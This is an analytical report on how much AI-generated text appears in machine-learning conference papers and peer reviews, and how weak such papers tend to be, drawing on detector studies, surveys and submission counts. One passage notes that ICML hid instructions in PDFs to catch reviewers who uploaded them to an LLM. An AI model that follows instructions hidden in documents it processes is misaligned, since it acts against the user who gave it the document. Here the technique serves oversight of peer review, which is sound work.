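In November 2025, the AI researcher Graham Neubig received reviews for ICLR 2026 that he suspected were AI-generated. According to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), he offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan all the conference's submissions and reviews. Pangram Labs replied the next day and scanned 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

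Pangram Labs published its results in Emi (2025), *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. For the papers, it extracted the main text from each PDF and removed the formatting, because LLMs favour certain formats and the layout alone could have caused false positives. It then scored each paper window by window. It found that 61% of the papers were mostly human-written, and it flagged more than half of the text in 9%. TechStory put the number of fully AI-generated papers at 199, or about 1%. ICLR had desk-rejected and removed some AI-generated papers before the scan, so the true figure was a little higher.

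Pangram flagged none of the ICLR and NeurIPS papers from before 2022, though some of those papers were in its training data. The company sells AI detection and ended its report by urging conferences to adopt it, so it had an interest in a striking result. Its result for papers was not very striking, however, since most ICLR authors in September 2025 were still writing most of their text themselves, or editing AI text enough that it looked human-written.

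That had changed by the time authors submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The chairs of its position paper track, for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results, required authors to write the text substantially themselves. They checked submissions with Pangram and compared the scores with those for other groups of papers, including the datasets and evaluations track and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

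| Papers | Number | Score of at least 50% | Score of at least 90% | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets papers, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets papers, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT accepted papers, 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
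| FAccT accepted papers, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The share of position papers scoring 100% rose from 8.2% to 28.2% in one year. The datasets papers are probably a better guide to ordinary machine-learning research, since most describe things their authors built or tested. Among these, the share scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% to 9.3%, and the share scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. The comparison with FAccT is weaker because its papers had already passed review, while the NeurIPS ones were submissions.

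A score of 100% on 300-word windows can overstate how much of a paper an LLM wrote, because Pangram might flag every window even if an author wrote two thirds of each. The chairs therefore reran the 2026 position papers with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%, and the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The share scoring at least 50% fell less, from 70.5% to 62.3%.

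Only part of that drop comes from removing false alarms, because Pangram also misses more AI text when it has fewer words to analyze. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers from start to finish. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but none did with 100-word windows, and only seven scored at least 90%. The 2.2% is therefore far too low as an estimate of how many papers an LLM wrote. If seven in ten fully AI-written papers score at least 90% with the smaller windows, the 12.7% would correspond to roughly 18% of submissions, though this correction is very rough because it relies on only ten test papers. The more solid finding is that at least half the text of most position papers looked AI-generated, whichever window size the chairs used.

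The chairs also tested whether ordinary editing could cause high scores. They took 100-word passages from ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 proofread them, copyedit them lightly or heavily, reorganise them and translate them. They also tried mixing human and AI edits. Pangram flagged none of the results. It did flag passages that GPT-5.5 had written from a one-sentence plan, and passages whose argument GPT-5.5 had changed. It never flagged a passage when the LLM had completed the last 20% or less.

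The test was too small to show whether this result conflicts with the 3% error rate that Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews. It covered six kinds of permitted editing and ten passages, which gave 60 chances for a false positive. If the errors were independent, a 3% error rate would still produce no false positives about one time in six.

The 3% rate is also for a single window, since a review usually fits in one. A paper has many windows, and if a polished paper has 30, each with an independent 3% chance of a wrong flag, the probability that half of them are wrongly flagged is far below one in a trillion. Saha and colleagues make this point but warn that the errors may not be independent. If an author's polished style sets off the detector on one page, it may well do so on every page. Nobody knows how many such authors there are, and they would be the ones treated unfairly on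 the basis of a high score.

The NeurIPS figures show that LLM-written prose became normal in these two tracks within a year. The scores don't show who did the research, so they aren't estimates of how many papers came from automated systems like FARS.

### Reviews

AI text was much more common in the ICLR 2026 reviews than in the papers. Emi reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated, and that more than half had some AI involvement. For reviews, the company used EditLens, a version of its detector that estimates how heavily an LLM has edited a text and places it in one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

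As a control, Pangram Labs ran EditLens on all the ICLR 2022 reviews, which reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed. EditLens classified none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, so false positives on purely human text can't explain the 21%. Light polishing can't explain it either, because even if people had written all 76,000 reviews and then carefully polished every one with an LLM, an error rate of 3.1% would have produced about 2,400 flags. EditLens flagged 15,899.

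The more serious objection to the 21% figure concerns reviews written partly by a person and partly by an LLM. In tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled 92.6% of reviews "AI" when an LLM had expanded a person's main points. These reviews were about four times as long as the points, so the LLM had supplied most of the words, but the person had decided what was wrong with the paper. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes many such reviews. The ICML survey makes this likely, since more than a fifth of reviewers under the permissive policy had an LLM expand their notes.

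*Sem-Detect* (2026) introduces another detector for peer reviews and compares it with EditLens on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as refined by an LLM and 44% as human. Sem-Detect classified 5% as AI-generated, 61% as refined and 34% as human. The combined shares of generated and refined reviews are roughly similar (56% and 66%), but the shares of AI-generated reviews differ by a factor of almost five. This suggests that estimates of AI-generated reviews depend heavily on the boundary between the two categories. The true labels are unknown, and Sem-Detect tends to put doubtful cases in the refined category, so its 5% may well be too low.

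The 21% is thus a fairly good estimate of the share of ICLR reviews with mostly LLM wording. The share in which an LLM also made the judgement is probably lower, perhaps by a lot, and no detector that analyses only the wording can measure it.

ICLR itself checked the 2026 reviews with two detectors and notified area chairs only of reviews that both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Requiring agreement greatly reduces false positives if the detectors make different mistakes, but helps much less if they make the same ones, for example on heavily polished text by non-native speakers.

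A smaller study, *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), trained a classifier on ICLR reviews from 2021 and found a rising share of AI-generated reviews in each year from 2022 to 2025. The classifier perfectly separated the 160 human reviews and 160 AI reviews from 2021, but it was trained on them, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy on later reviews. Reviewers finished writing the ICLR 2022 and 2023 reviews before ChatGPT came out, so any rise between those two years is more likely to be error than LLM use.

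### What reviewers reported at ICML 2026

Surveying people avoids having to infer LLM use from wording, and it can show what they used an LLM for. Kim and colleagues ran their anonymous ICML survey for two weeks in July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions. Of the 1,486 respondents, 1,311 were reviewers, about 7% of all ICML reviewers.

About half of these reviewers (50.5%) had used an LLM for their ICML reviews. The share was 91.5% under the permissive policy and 22.5% (165 of 732) under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs.

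Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% (155 of 425) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited. The most common was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), followed by having an LLM draft an outline or parts of the review (16.2%) and having it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). These figures exclude uses that the policy did not mention, such as expanding notes into full text. They also exclude help with understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' replies, which 15.3% of reviewers reported. The share of rule-breakers would be larger under a stricter reading of the ban on delegating judgement.

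Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses mostly blamed too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Some said that the LLM had affected their opinions. One reviewer may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which the permissive policy was meant to prevent. Of the LLM users who answered, 83.7% said they had read and checked its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

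Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 76.3% said the tools saved them time and 12.5% said they spent longer. Among reviewers who had not used one, 61.7% of those who gave a reason cited the rules. Many also had other objections, including distrust of LLMs (21.5%) and a wish to form their own judgement (22.2%). Still, use would probably rise further if conferences dropped their restrictions.

People tend to under-report breaking rules, even anonymously. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award also made up 41% of respondents, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the share who broke the conservative policy hardly changed, at 23.3%. But reweighting can't correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey.

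Other measurements of the same behaviour gave very different results. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs to catch reviewers who uploaded them to an LLM, and these exposed about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy. This is only a lower bound on how many reviewers broke the rule, because the method missed anyone who didn't upload the PDF or whose LLM ignored the instructions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*, report that Pangram labelled 47.8% of a sample of reviews of conservative-policy papers as AI or mixed. They warn that this figure is hard to interpret because it includes anything from a few edited sentences to a fully AI-generated review. But Pangram rarely gives either label to purely human text, so the survey's 22.5% is probably too low.

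Area chairs used LLMs about as much as reviewers did. Of the 160 who answered, 75 (46.9%) had used one, although ICML had given them no guidance on whether they could. Some used LLMs to polish text or combine reviewers' opinions. Of those who described their use, 16.7% had an LLM help them understand papers, 13.9% had it check their meta-reviews for completeness or accuracy, and only four people (5.6%) said it had drafted part of a meta-review.

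## How much of the growth in submissions comes from AI?

AI tools probably caused a minority of the growth in submissions up to 2025 and a larger share since, but nobody has measured either share. AI adds a submission only when someone submits a paper they would not otherwise have written or finished in time. Detectors can't identify these papers, because an author who used AI to write much of the text may well have submitted the paper without AI.

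### Submissions by year

The ICLR counts below come from Paper Copilot, except the 2026 count, which is ICLR's own, and the 2027 count, which is unofficial. The NeurIPS counts up to 2024 also come from Paper Copilot, and the 2025 count comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR submissions are due in the September before the conference, so ICLR 2023 submissions were due about two months before ChatGPT came out. NeurIPS submissions are due in May of the conference year.

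| Year | ICLR | Change | NeurIPS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 490 | | 3,240 | |
| 2018 | 1,013 | +107% | 4,856 | +50% |
| 2019 | 1,579 | +56% | 6,743 | +39% |
| 2020 | 2,594 | +64% | 9,467 | +40% |
| 2021 | 3,014 | +16% | 9,122 | −4% |
| 2022 | 3,422 | +14% | 10,411 | +14% |
| 2023 | 4,955 | +45% | 12,345 | +19% |
| 2024 | 7,304 | +47% | 15,671 | +27% |
| 2025 | 11,672 | +60% | 21,575 | +38% |
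| 2026 | 19,525 | +67% | 30,709 | +42% |
| 2027 | about 60,000 | about +200% | | |

The 2027 figure comes from an October social media post by the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026). The post included a screenshot of a table by another researcher, Denny Zhou, who wrote that ICLR had received more submissions for 2027 than for all earlier years combined. The table's total for those earlier years, 55,972, is almost the same as the sum of Paper Copilot's counts, so it seems sound. The 60,000 may include abstracts that never became full papers, as well as papers over the conference's new submission limits. ICLR planned to desk-reject the excess papers at random after the deadline. But even if a third dropped out, the remaining 40,000 would be twice the 2026 total.

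Kim and colleagues report that submissions to ICML grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, or about 56% a year. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference. About 23,000 remained after the organisers removed papers that broke the rules, almost twice the number reviewed the year before. The page for AAAI's 2027 conference gives no submission count (AAAI, 2026).

Conferences in neighbouring fields have grown more slowly. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, went from 3,182 submissions in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026, or about 28% a year. FAccT (2026) reports a rise of 21.3% in one year, from 812 to 985. Researchers in these fields can use the same AI tools as those who submit to ICML, so the tools alone can't explain why ICML grew twice as fast as CHI. The tools may help machine-learning researchers more, since much of their work is programming that a coding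 agent can do. But the simpler explanation for most of the difference is that machine learning attracted more new researchers.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

ICLR's chairs wrote that much of the growth came before AI tools could play a substantive role in research, and submission counts support this. Between 2017 and 2020, when no AI system could draft a usable paper, submissions almost tripled at NeurIPS and grew 5.3-fold at ICLR. Between 2023 and 2026, they grew 2.5-fold at NeurIPS and 3.9-fold at ICLR.

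The latest acceleration at ICLR also started before ChatGPT. Growth in submissions rose from 14% to 45% with the 2023 conference, which took submissions in September 2022. Growth was 47% the following year, the first in which authors could use ChatGPT. Any effect of the early chatbots on submissions was too small to see in ICLR's total.

These comparisons don't rule out a sizeable effect from AI in 2025 and 2026. To grow by 60%, a conference with 1,000 submissions needs 600 more, while one with 12,000 needs about 7,000 more, so percentage growth should eventually slow. It had already slowed in 2021 and 2022, and AI may be one reason it sped up again.

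Nothing like the jump in submissions at ICLR 2027 happened before AI. If submissions had grown by 67% again, there would have been about 32,700, which leaves about 27,000 of the 60,000 unexplained. The number of trained machine-learning researchers can't have tripled in a year, so existing authors must have submitted more papers each, or many people from outside the field must have submitted for the first time. AI tools make both much easier. The new limits make it unlikely that a few people submitting dozens of papers each caused the jump.

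But NeurIPS submissions grew by only 42% in 2026, barely faster than the year before, which is odd if AI suddenly made papers so easy to produce. Good coding agents were already available when authors submitted in May. Perhaps authors took until the summer to change their habits, or the ICLR count is too high. Some papers also probably moved from one conference to the next. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports 7,896 accepted main-track papers, so about 22,800 NeurIPS submissions did not get in and could be submitted elsewhere.

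### More researchers, resubmissions and pressure to publish

ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors and AAAI-26 had over 75,000. About 20,000 of AAAI's submissions came from China. Comparing the growth in authors with the growth in papers would show whether the increase came from new researchers, including those who moved in from other fields, or from each author producing more papers. But conferences usually publish the number of authors for only one year, so these totals aren't enough to make that comparison.

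Authors also resubmit rejected papers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that authors write 1,000 new papers for each round of conferences, that 27% of submissions get in and that authors resubmit 80% of the others to the next round. The total number of submissions per round then settles at

1,000 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.73) ≈ 2,400

so more than half of the submissions are old papers. A constant rate of resubmission makes the total larger but doesn't make it grow. A falling acceptance rate adds a little growth. If conferences had accepted 32%, as ICLR did in 2022, the total would be about 2,190, so the fall to 27% adds only 10%.

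Resubmission matters much more if authors become more willing to try again. In the same example, raising the share of rejected papers that authors resubmit from 50% to 80% increases the total by about half, from 1,570 to 2,400, with no increase in new papers. AI tools probably have this effect, since an agent can reformat a paper for another conference, address the old reviews and run a missing experiment in a day or two. A study that counted only new papers would miss this part of AI's contribution.

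Pressure to publish existed long before LLMs, as the earlier growth in submissions shows, but it makes AI tools more attractive. According to ICLR's chairs, academic and industry jobs have become more competitive, and both newcomers and established researchers feel pressure to use AI to produce far more papers than reviewers can handle. The pressure therefore increases AI's effect on submissions. A tool that halves the work needed for a paper will lead to many more submissions in a field where people need a long publication list than in one where they don't.

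### Do people write more papers once they use an LLM?

The best-known study of this question is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the repositories arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law).

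Kusumegi and colleagues estimated LLM use in each abstract from its word frequencies, much as Liang and colleagues did with reviews. They learned human word frequencies from abstracts written before 2023 and LLM frequencies from GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. They counted an author as an LLM adopter from the month of the author's first abstract with estimated LLM use above a threshold. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

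Output among researchers who adopted LLMs rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained more than those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (43.0% versus 23.7% on arXiv). This makes sense if LLMs mainly save writing time, because writing in a second language takes longer.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that their study doesn't establish causation. People choose whether and when to use an LLM, and adopters may differ from other researchers in ways that would raise their output anyway. A doctoral student with three half-finished projects has more reason to get help with writing than someone starting a long experiment, and ambitious people may try new tools earlier. The method also can't tell which co-author used the LLM, so someone who joins a large, productive team may look like an adopter without having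 used one.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identifies a more serious problem with how the study dates adoption. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n papers in a month is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20%, that chance is 20% in a month with one paper and 67% in a month with five. The study therefore tends to date an author's adoption to a month in which they had many papers.

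The month before adoption causes the larger problem, because the study measures all later output against it. By definition, the detector flagged none of the author's papers that month, which is more likely when the author has few papers. Suppose an author averages one paper a month throughout, and the detector flags 30% of papers at random. If papers arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard assumption, the author's average for the month before the first flag is 0.7. Later months average 1, so output appears to rise by 43% even though the author's rate stayed the same.

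Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changed. The original method found a statistically significant increase in 99.8% of tests, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis from public data and replaced the LLM detector with rules unrelated to LLMs. The table shows their average coefficients as percentages.

| What counted as adopting an LLM | Apparent rise in output |
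|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the LLM detector | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| First abstract flagged at random | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the LLM detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Authors' productivity seems to rise as much after they use the word "data" as after they use an LLM. Subtracting the 12% in the last row from 43% doesn't give the true effect, because the bias grows with the share of papers flagged, and the detector flagged fewer papers before ChatGPT. The bias might also explain some of the gap between Asian and English-speaking authors, if the detector flags second-language writers' abstracts more often.

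The original study can't distinguish a large effect of LLMs on output from none, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that there is no effect. The study also left out the main AI subfields, such as machine learning and computer vision, to avoid confusing the effect of LLMs with the rapid growth of AI research. It therefore largely excludes the researchers who submit most to ICLR and ICML.

Even if the 36.2% were correct and every ICML author had gained that much, AI would explain only part of the growth. Without that gain, ICML 2026 would still have received about 18,100 papers, 2.8 times the 2023 number, instead of 24,661. But the data end in June 2024, before agents could run whole experiments, so the effect of today's tools could be several times larger.

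### Papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors

Twenty percent of ICLR 2026 submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors. About 40% of these papers had authors with more than one such submission, and about 15% had a single author. ICLR's chairs wrote that much of the recent rise in submissions across machine-learning conferences comes from papers whose authors aren't qualified to review, and that many such papers clearly involve low-quality or AI-generated content.

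ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers in this group. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The overall acceptance rate implies that these rates were very roughly 16% and 31%, if withdrawn papers count as reviewed. (A quarter of 3,900 is about 980, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for the whole conference. The chairs may have included papers that they had removed before the official count, so all of these figures are approximate.)

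These papers can't explain most of the growth. ICLR received 7,853 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, so 3,900 papers would be about half of the increase if there had been none of this kind in 2025. There must have been some, so the true share is smaller. In Kim and colleagues' ICML figures, authors outnumber reviewers by more than four to one, which also suggests that unqualified authors are normal in a field that trains many students.

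The lower acceptance rate isn't good evidence of AI use either. People who have never published at a major conference would do worse than experienced researchers even if nobody used AI, and ICLR's chairs say that many of the papers in the group were excellent. A rise in the group's share between 2025 and 2027 would be more informative, and the chairs expected much higher numbers for 2027.

More direct evidence comes from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which in June 2026 limited how many papers each author can submit per year because its submissions were growing rapidly. One of its editors-in-chief picked ten papers that the journal was about to desk-reject and asked their authors to talk through the work. Most failed to answer basic and technical questions about it, so they probably could not have written their papers without help from AI or someone else.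 The sample is tiny and the editor chose it from the weakest submissions, so it shows that such papers exist but not how common they are.

### What happens when submissions double and reviewers don't

The average number of reviews per reviewer is

submissions × reviews per paper / reviewers

At ICLR 2026, the average was 4.2 reviews per reviewer (19,525 submissions × 3.9 reviews per submission / 18,054 reviewers). If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, either each reviewer must write twice as many reviews or each paper must get half as many. The table also shows what 60,000 submissions would require, again at three hours per review.

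| | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews per paper | Reviews per reviewer | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 13 |
| Double, with more work each | 39,050 | 18,054 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 25 |
| Double, with fewer reviews | 39,050 | 18,054 | 1.95 | 4.2 | 13 |
| 60,000, same reviewers | 60,000 | 18,054 | 3.9 | 13 | 39 |
| 60,000, same work each | 60,000 | 55,500 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 13 |

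Thirteen reviews in three weeks would add a full week of work to a researcher's job. Two reviews per paper would make decisions much noisier, since one harsh or careless reviewer would determine half of the average score.

Reciprocal reviewing is supposed to prevent a reviewer shortage by making the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers. But if each paper needs four reviews and one of its authors writes three, the conference is one review short per paper. The average supply falls to 2.4 reviews per paper if 20% of papers have no qualified author, and to 1.5 if half have none. It falls further when one author reviews on behalf of several papers. Volunteers and authors who review more than the minimum have to make up the difference.

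Growth in submissions due to AI strains peer review more than growth due to new researchers. A new doctoral student who submits papers will usually be able to review within a few years, whereas an established researcher using AI to write four papers instead of two adds submissions but no reviewers.

AAAI recruited more reviewers to handle its growth in submissions. Its 2026 committee had over 28,000 members, nearly three times as many as the year before, while the number of papers under review doubled. In the first phase, AAAI matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers. Each paper got three reviewers and a senior committee member, so reviewers averaged fewer than three papers each. The larger committee is probably less experienced, because a committee that nearly triples in a year must take in many researchers at the start of their careers. ICLR's chairs warn that such researchers may miss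 common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge whether a finding is new.

### What data would settle it

The most useful data would be a record of every submission by each author over several years, including rejected papers. ICLR could produce one now, because OpenReview keeps rejected papers and their authors' names. Researchers could then split each year's growth into papers from new authors, additional papers from returning authors, and resubmitted papers. If returning authors' output had been flat until 2025 and then jumped, AI would be the most likely cause. Matching papers across ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI would be harder, since ICML and NeurIPS don't publish most of their rejected papers.

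Such a record still wouldn't show which authors used AI, or how. Researchers need a measure of AI use that doesn't depend on how many papers someone writes, such as the date a university bought a coding agent for its staff. Disclosure statements would help only if authors filled them in honestly, which they have little reason to do while reviewers may hold AI use against them.

An experiment would give the clearest answer. A funder could give a randomly chosen half of a group of machine-learning doctoral students a large budget for coding agents and count everyone's submissions over the next two years. If students submit about one paper a year on average, around 400 in each half would be enough to detect a 20% rise with one year of data. Nearly all of them will already use some AI, and it is probably too late to find a comparison group that uses none, so the experiment would measure the effect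 of having more of it.

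## Are papers written with AI weaker?

Papers that contain a lot of AI-generated text seem to be weaker on average, but nobody has shown that using AI makes them weaker. Another possible explanation is that careless or inexperienced authors rely on AI the most. Researchers and editors have looked for weaknesses by checking references, asking authors to explain their work, and comparing the amount of AI text in papers with reviewers' decisions.

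### Fabricated references

Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, so a made-up reference is the easiest fault to prove. Deciding which citation errors count as hallucinations is harder. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, distinguish flawed citations from hallucinated ones. A flawed citation has a misspelt name, a dead link or another common human slip. A hallucinated one has errors typical of LLMs, such as a title blended from two real papers, invented co-authors or a first name guessed from an initial. One of their examples cites a real paper but lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith".

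ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for hallucinated references. Software looked up each paper's references in several bibliographic databases and with a web search. The programme chairs wrote that this step had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. They desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

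The chairs gave no figure for the errors, but GPTZero published one for its own similar tool. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, describes a test on 300 submissions. The tool flagged 90 papers, and people confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50 of them, so 44% of the flagged papers were false alarms. ICLR's automatic step may have had a similar share of false alarms. GPTZero's co-founder Alex Cui said the company was working with ICLR to run the same check on all its submissions, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*.

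At 40 false alarms per 300 papers, GPTZero's tool would wrongly flag about 2,600 of ICLR's 20,000 submissions, which is why the human checks mattered so much. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist quoted by BetaKit, worried that a tool with 99% accuracy would wrongly flag 200. That figure is too low because the 99% is the share of flawed citations that GPTZero says its tool catches, and a tool can catch nearly all of them while also flagging many good ones.

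The 50 confirmed papers are 17% of the sample. At that rate, more than 3,000 submissions across the whole conference would have had a hallucinated reference, yet ICLR desk-rejected only 779 papers for all reasons combined. Some authors may have withdrawn their papers first, and GPTZero may have counted errors that ICLR's chairs forgave. The 300 sampled papers may also have been worse than average.

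According to GPTZero's list, the 50 papers had an average review score of 3.2 out of 10, and 35 scored below 4. Papers withdrawn from ICLR 2025, the weakest group that year, averaged 4.05 on a slightly different scale. According to Esau and colleagues, most reviewers missed the fake references, so they must have marked these papers down mainly for other reasons. This is decent evidence that authors who don't check their references also tend to write weaker papers. But two of the 50 averaged 8, which normally means acceptance.

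Hallucinated references were much rarer among accepted papers. Shmatko and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 hallucinated references in just over 50 papers, about 1% of those scanned. One paper had 13 of them. Reviewing probably explains part of the difference from ICLR, since only four of the 50 ICLR papers had an average review score of 6 or more. NeurIPS authors also submitted in May 2025, four months before ICLR authors, when fewer of them may have been using LLMs for their references.

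Fabricated references are becoming more common in biomedical papers too. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a study in *The Lancet* of papers in the PubMed Central archive. The share with at least one made-up reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 in early 2026.

A paper with a wrong citation can still have correct results. The NeurIPS board made this point to *Fortune* (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*), and suggested that an author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted reference. At least one case on GPTZero's list looks like this. The published reference had the wrong title and only the first author right, but the authors wrote to correct it, and the paper they had meant to cite was real. An error like that doesn't affect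 the experiments. It is more serious when the argument depends on the missing paper, for example if an author cites it as proof that a method works. GPTZero checked whether the references existed, and that check can't distinguish these cases.

Hallucinated references are also a poor guide to how much of a paper an LLM wrote. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that around half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or had used AI heavily. The other half presumably came from people who wrote most of the text themselves and used an LLM for the bibliography. It's hard to know whether half is a lot without the same figure for papers with clean references. A hallucinated reference does show that nobody checked that line of the paper, which gives reviewers a good reason to check the others.

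### Can the authors explain their own papers?

An author who used AI for most of the work may not understand the result. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tested this in August 2026 with the interviews mentioned earlier. The ten papers were all due for desk rejection, and he messaged their authors through OpenReview to ask for a conversation before any review. 机器之心 reports what happened to each paper.

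| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Authors withdrew the paper | 1 |
| Author said they had no time to talk | 1 |
| Author booked a meeting but did not appear | 1 |
| Author answered every question | 1 |
| Author explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Author could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The seven people Shah met ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. His basic questions covered the problem the paper addressed, its notation and the results it claimed. The harder ones covered particular formulas, theorems and experimental choices. Each of the three people who failed the basic questions was the sole author of their paper, so a coauthor's absence couldn't explain the failures. Two of them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several main results claimed in its abstract.

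Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers, and Pangram scored both emails as 100% AI. In another meeting, an author describing the analysis unknowingly gave a full account of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant.

TMLR rejected all ten papers, including the one whose author answered every question. Shah found a serious error in one of that paper's main conclusions, and the author agreed that the conclusion was wrong. TMLR let only this author submit a corrected version. An author can therefore understand a paper well and still get the science wrong, which an interview alone would not reveal.

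The trial can't show what share of authors are unable to explain their papers, because Shah picked a few papers informally from the weakest submissions. Even if the seven interviewed authors had been a random sample, three failures would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 82%. The three authors who never met Shah may also have understood less than the others, in which case the failure rate would have been higher if they had been interviewed. The interviews also tested understanding rather than AI use, so an author could have failed because another person had written the paper.

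The group he sampled from is sizable, however. 机器之心 reports that TMLR desk-rejected about 6% of submissions in 2023 and now desk-rejects about 53%, even though submissions tripled in the past year. Stricter editors may explain part of the rise, but TMLR's standard is fairly modest, since it requires evidence for a paper's claims but not novelty.

Shah had no comparison group of authors known to have done their own work. A later study he ran with Justin Payan, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh partly fills this gap. Their test, greCAPTCHA, generates questions from a paper and the author's statement of their contribution. The questions cover, for instance, why the authors made a choice that the paper doesn't justify, or when the method would fail. Thirty-one researchers answered questions about their own paper and about an unfamiliar one.

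In the test, a randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish beforehand, then scored 1.3 on it and 51 on his own. So real authors can usually answer questions that a quick AI explanation doesn't prepare people for. But even at its best setting the test was wrong in about 20% of cases, and some participants pointed out that a co-author had done the part they were asked about. The three TMLR authors who struggled only with details are therefore weaker evidence than the three who failed the basics.

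Interviews also take a lot of time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, even though he used an LLM to help him understand them.

### What expert readers found

The most direct evidence on quality comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026, which covers research on how neural networks compute their outputs internally. It received 801 submissions, up from 320 seven months earlier and 143 in 2024. The chairs, who are specialists in the field, read hundreds of the abstracts between them. They often read an abstract three times and still couldn't work out what the paper claimed.

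The chairs ran every submission and review through Pangram, using the same windows and thresholds as the NeurIPS position paper track. Heavily AI-generated papers had a much lower acceptance rate than papers Pangram classified as human-written. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged. The amount of AI text rose steadily from the spotlights through the lower tiers of accepted papers to the rejected and desk-rejected ones.

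The result for desk-rejected papers is partly circular. Before review, the chairs used Pangram to find abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and separate software to find made-up references. A chair then read each flagged paper, and the chairs removed 59 of the 801 for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrications. Since Pangram helped choose the candidates, the removed papers were bound to contain a lot of AI text. The gap between accepted and rejected papers doesn't have this problem, because reviewers and area chairs made those decisions.

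Reviewers may still have reacted to the style of the papers as well as the research. Many people can recognise typical LLM prose, and a reviewer who is tired of it may score a paper lower, which would explain part of the correlation. Human reviewers have also given LLM-assisted papers lower scores elsewhere, but those results don't separate the two explanations either. Researchers could separate them by having an LLM rewrite strong human papers without changing their content, then sending the two versions to different reviewers.

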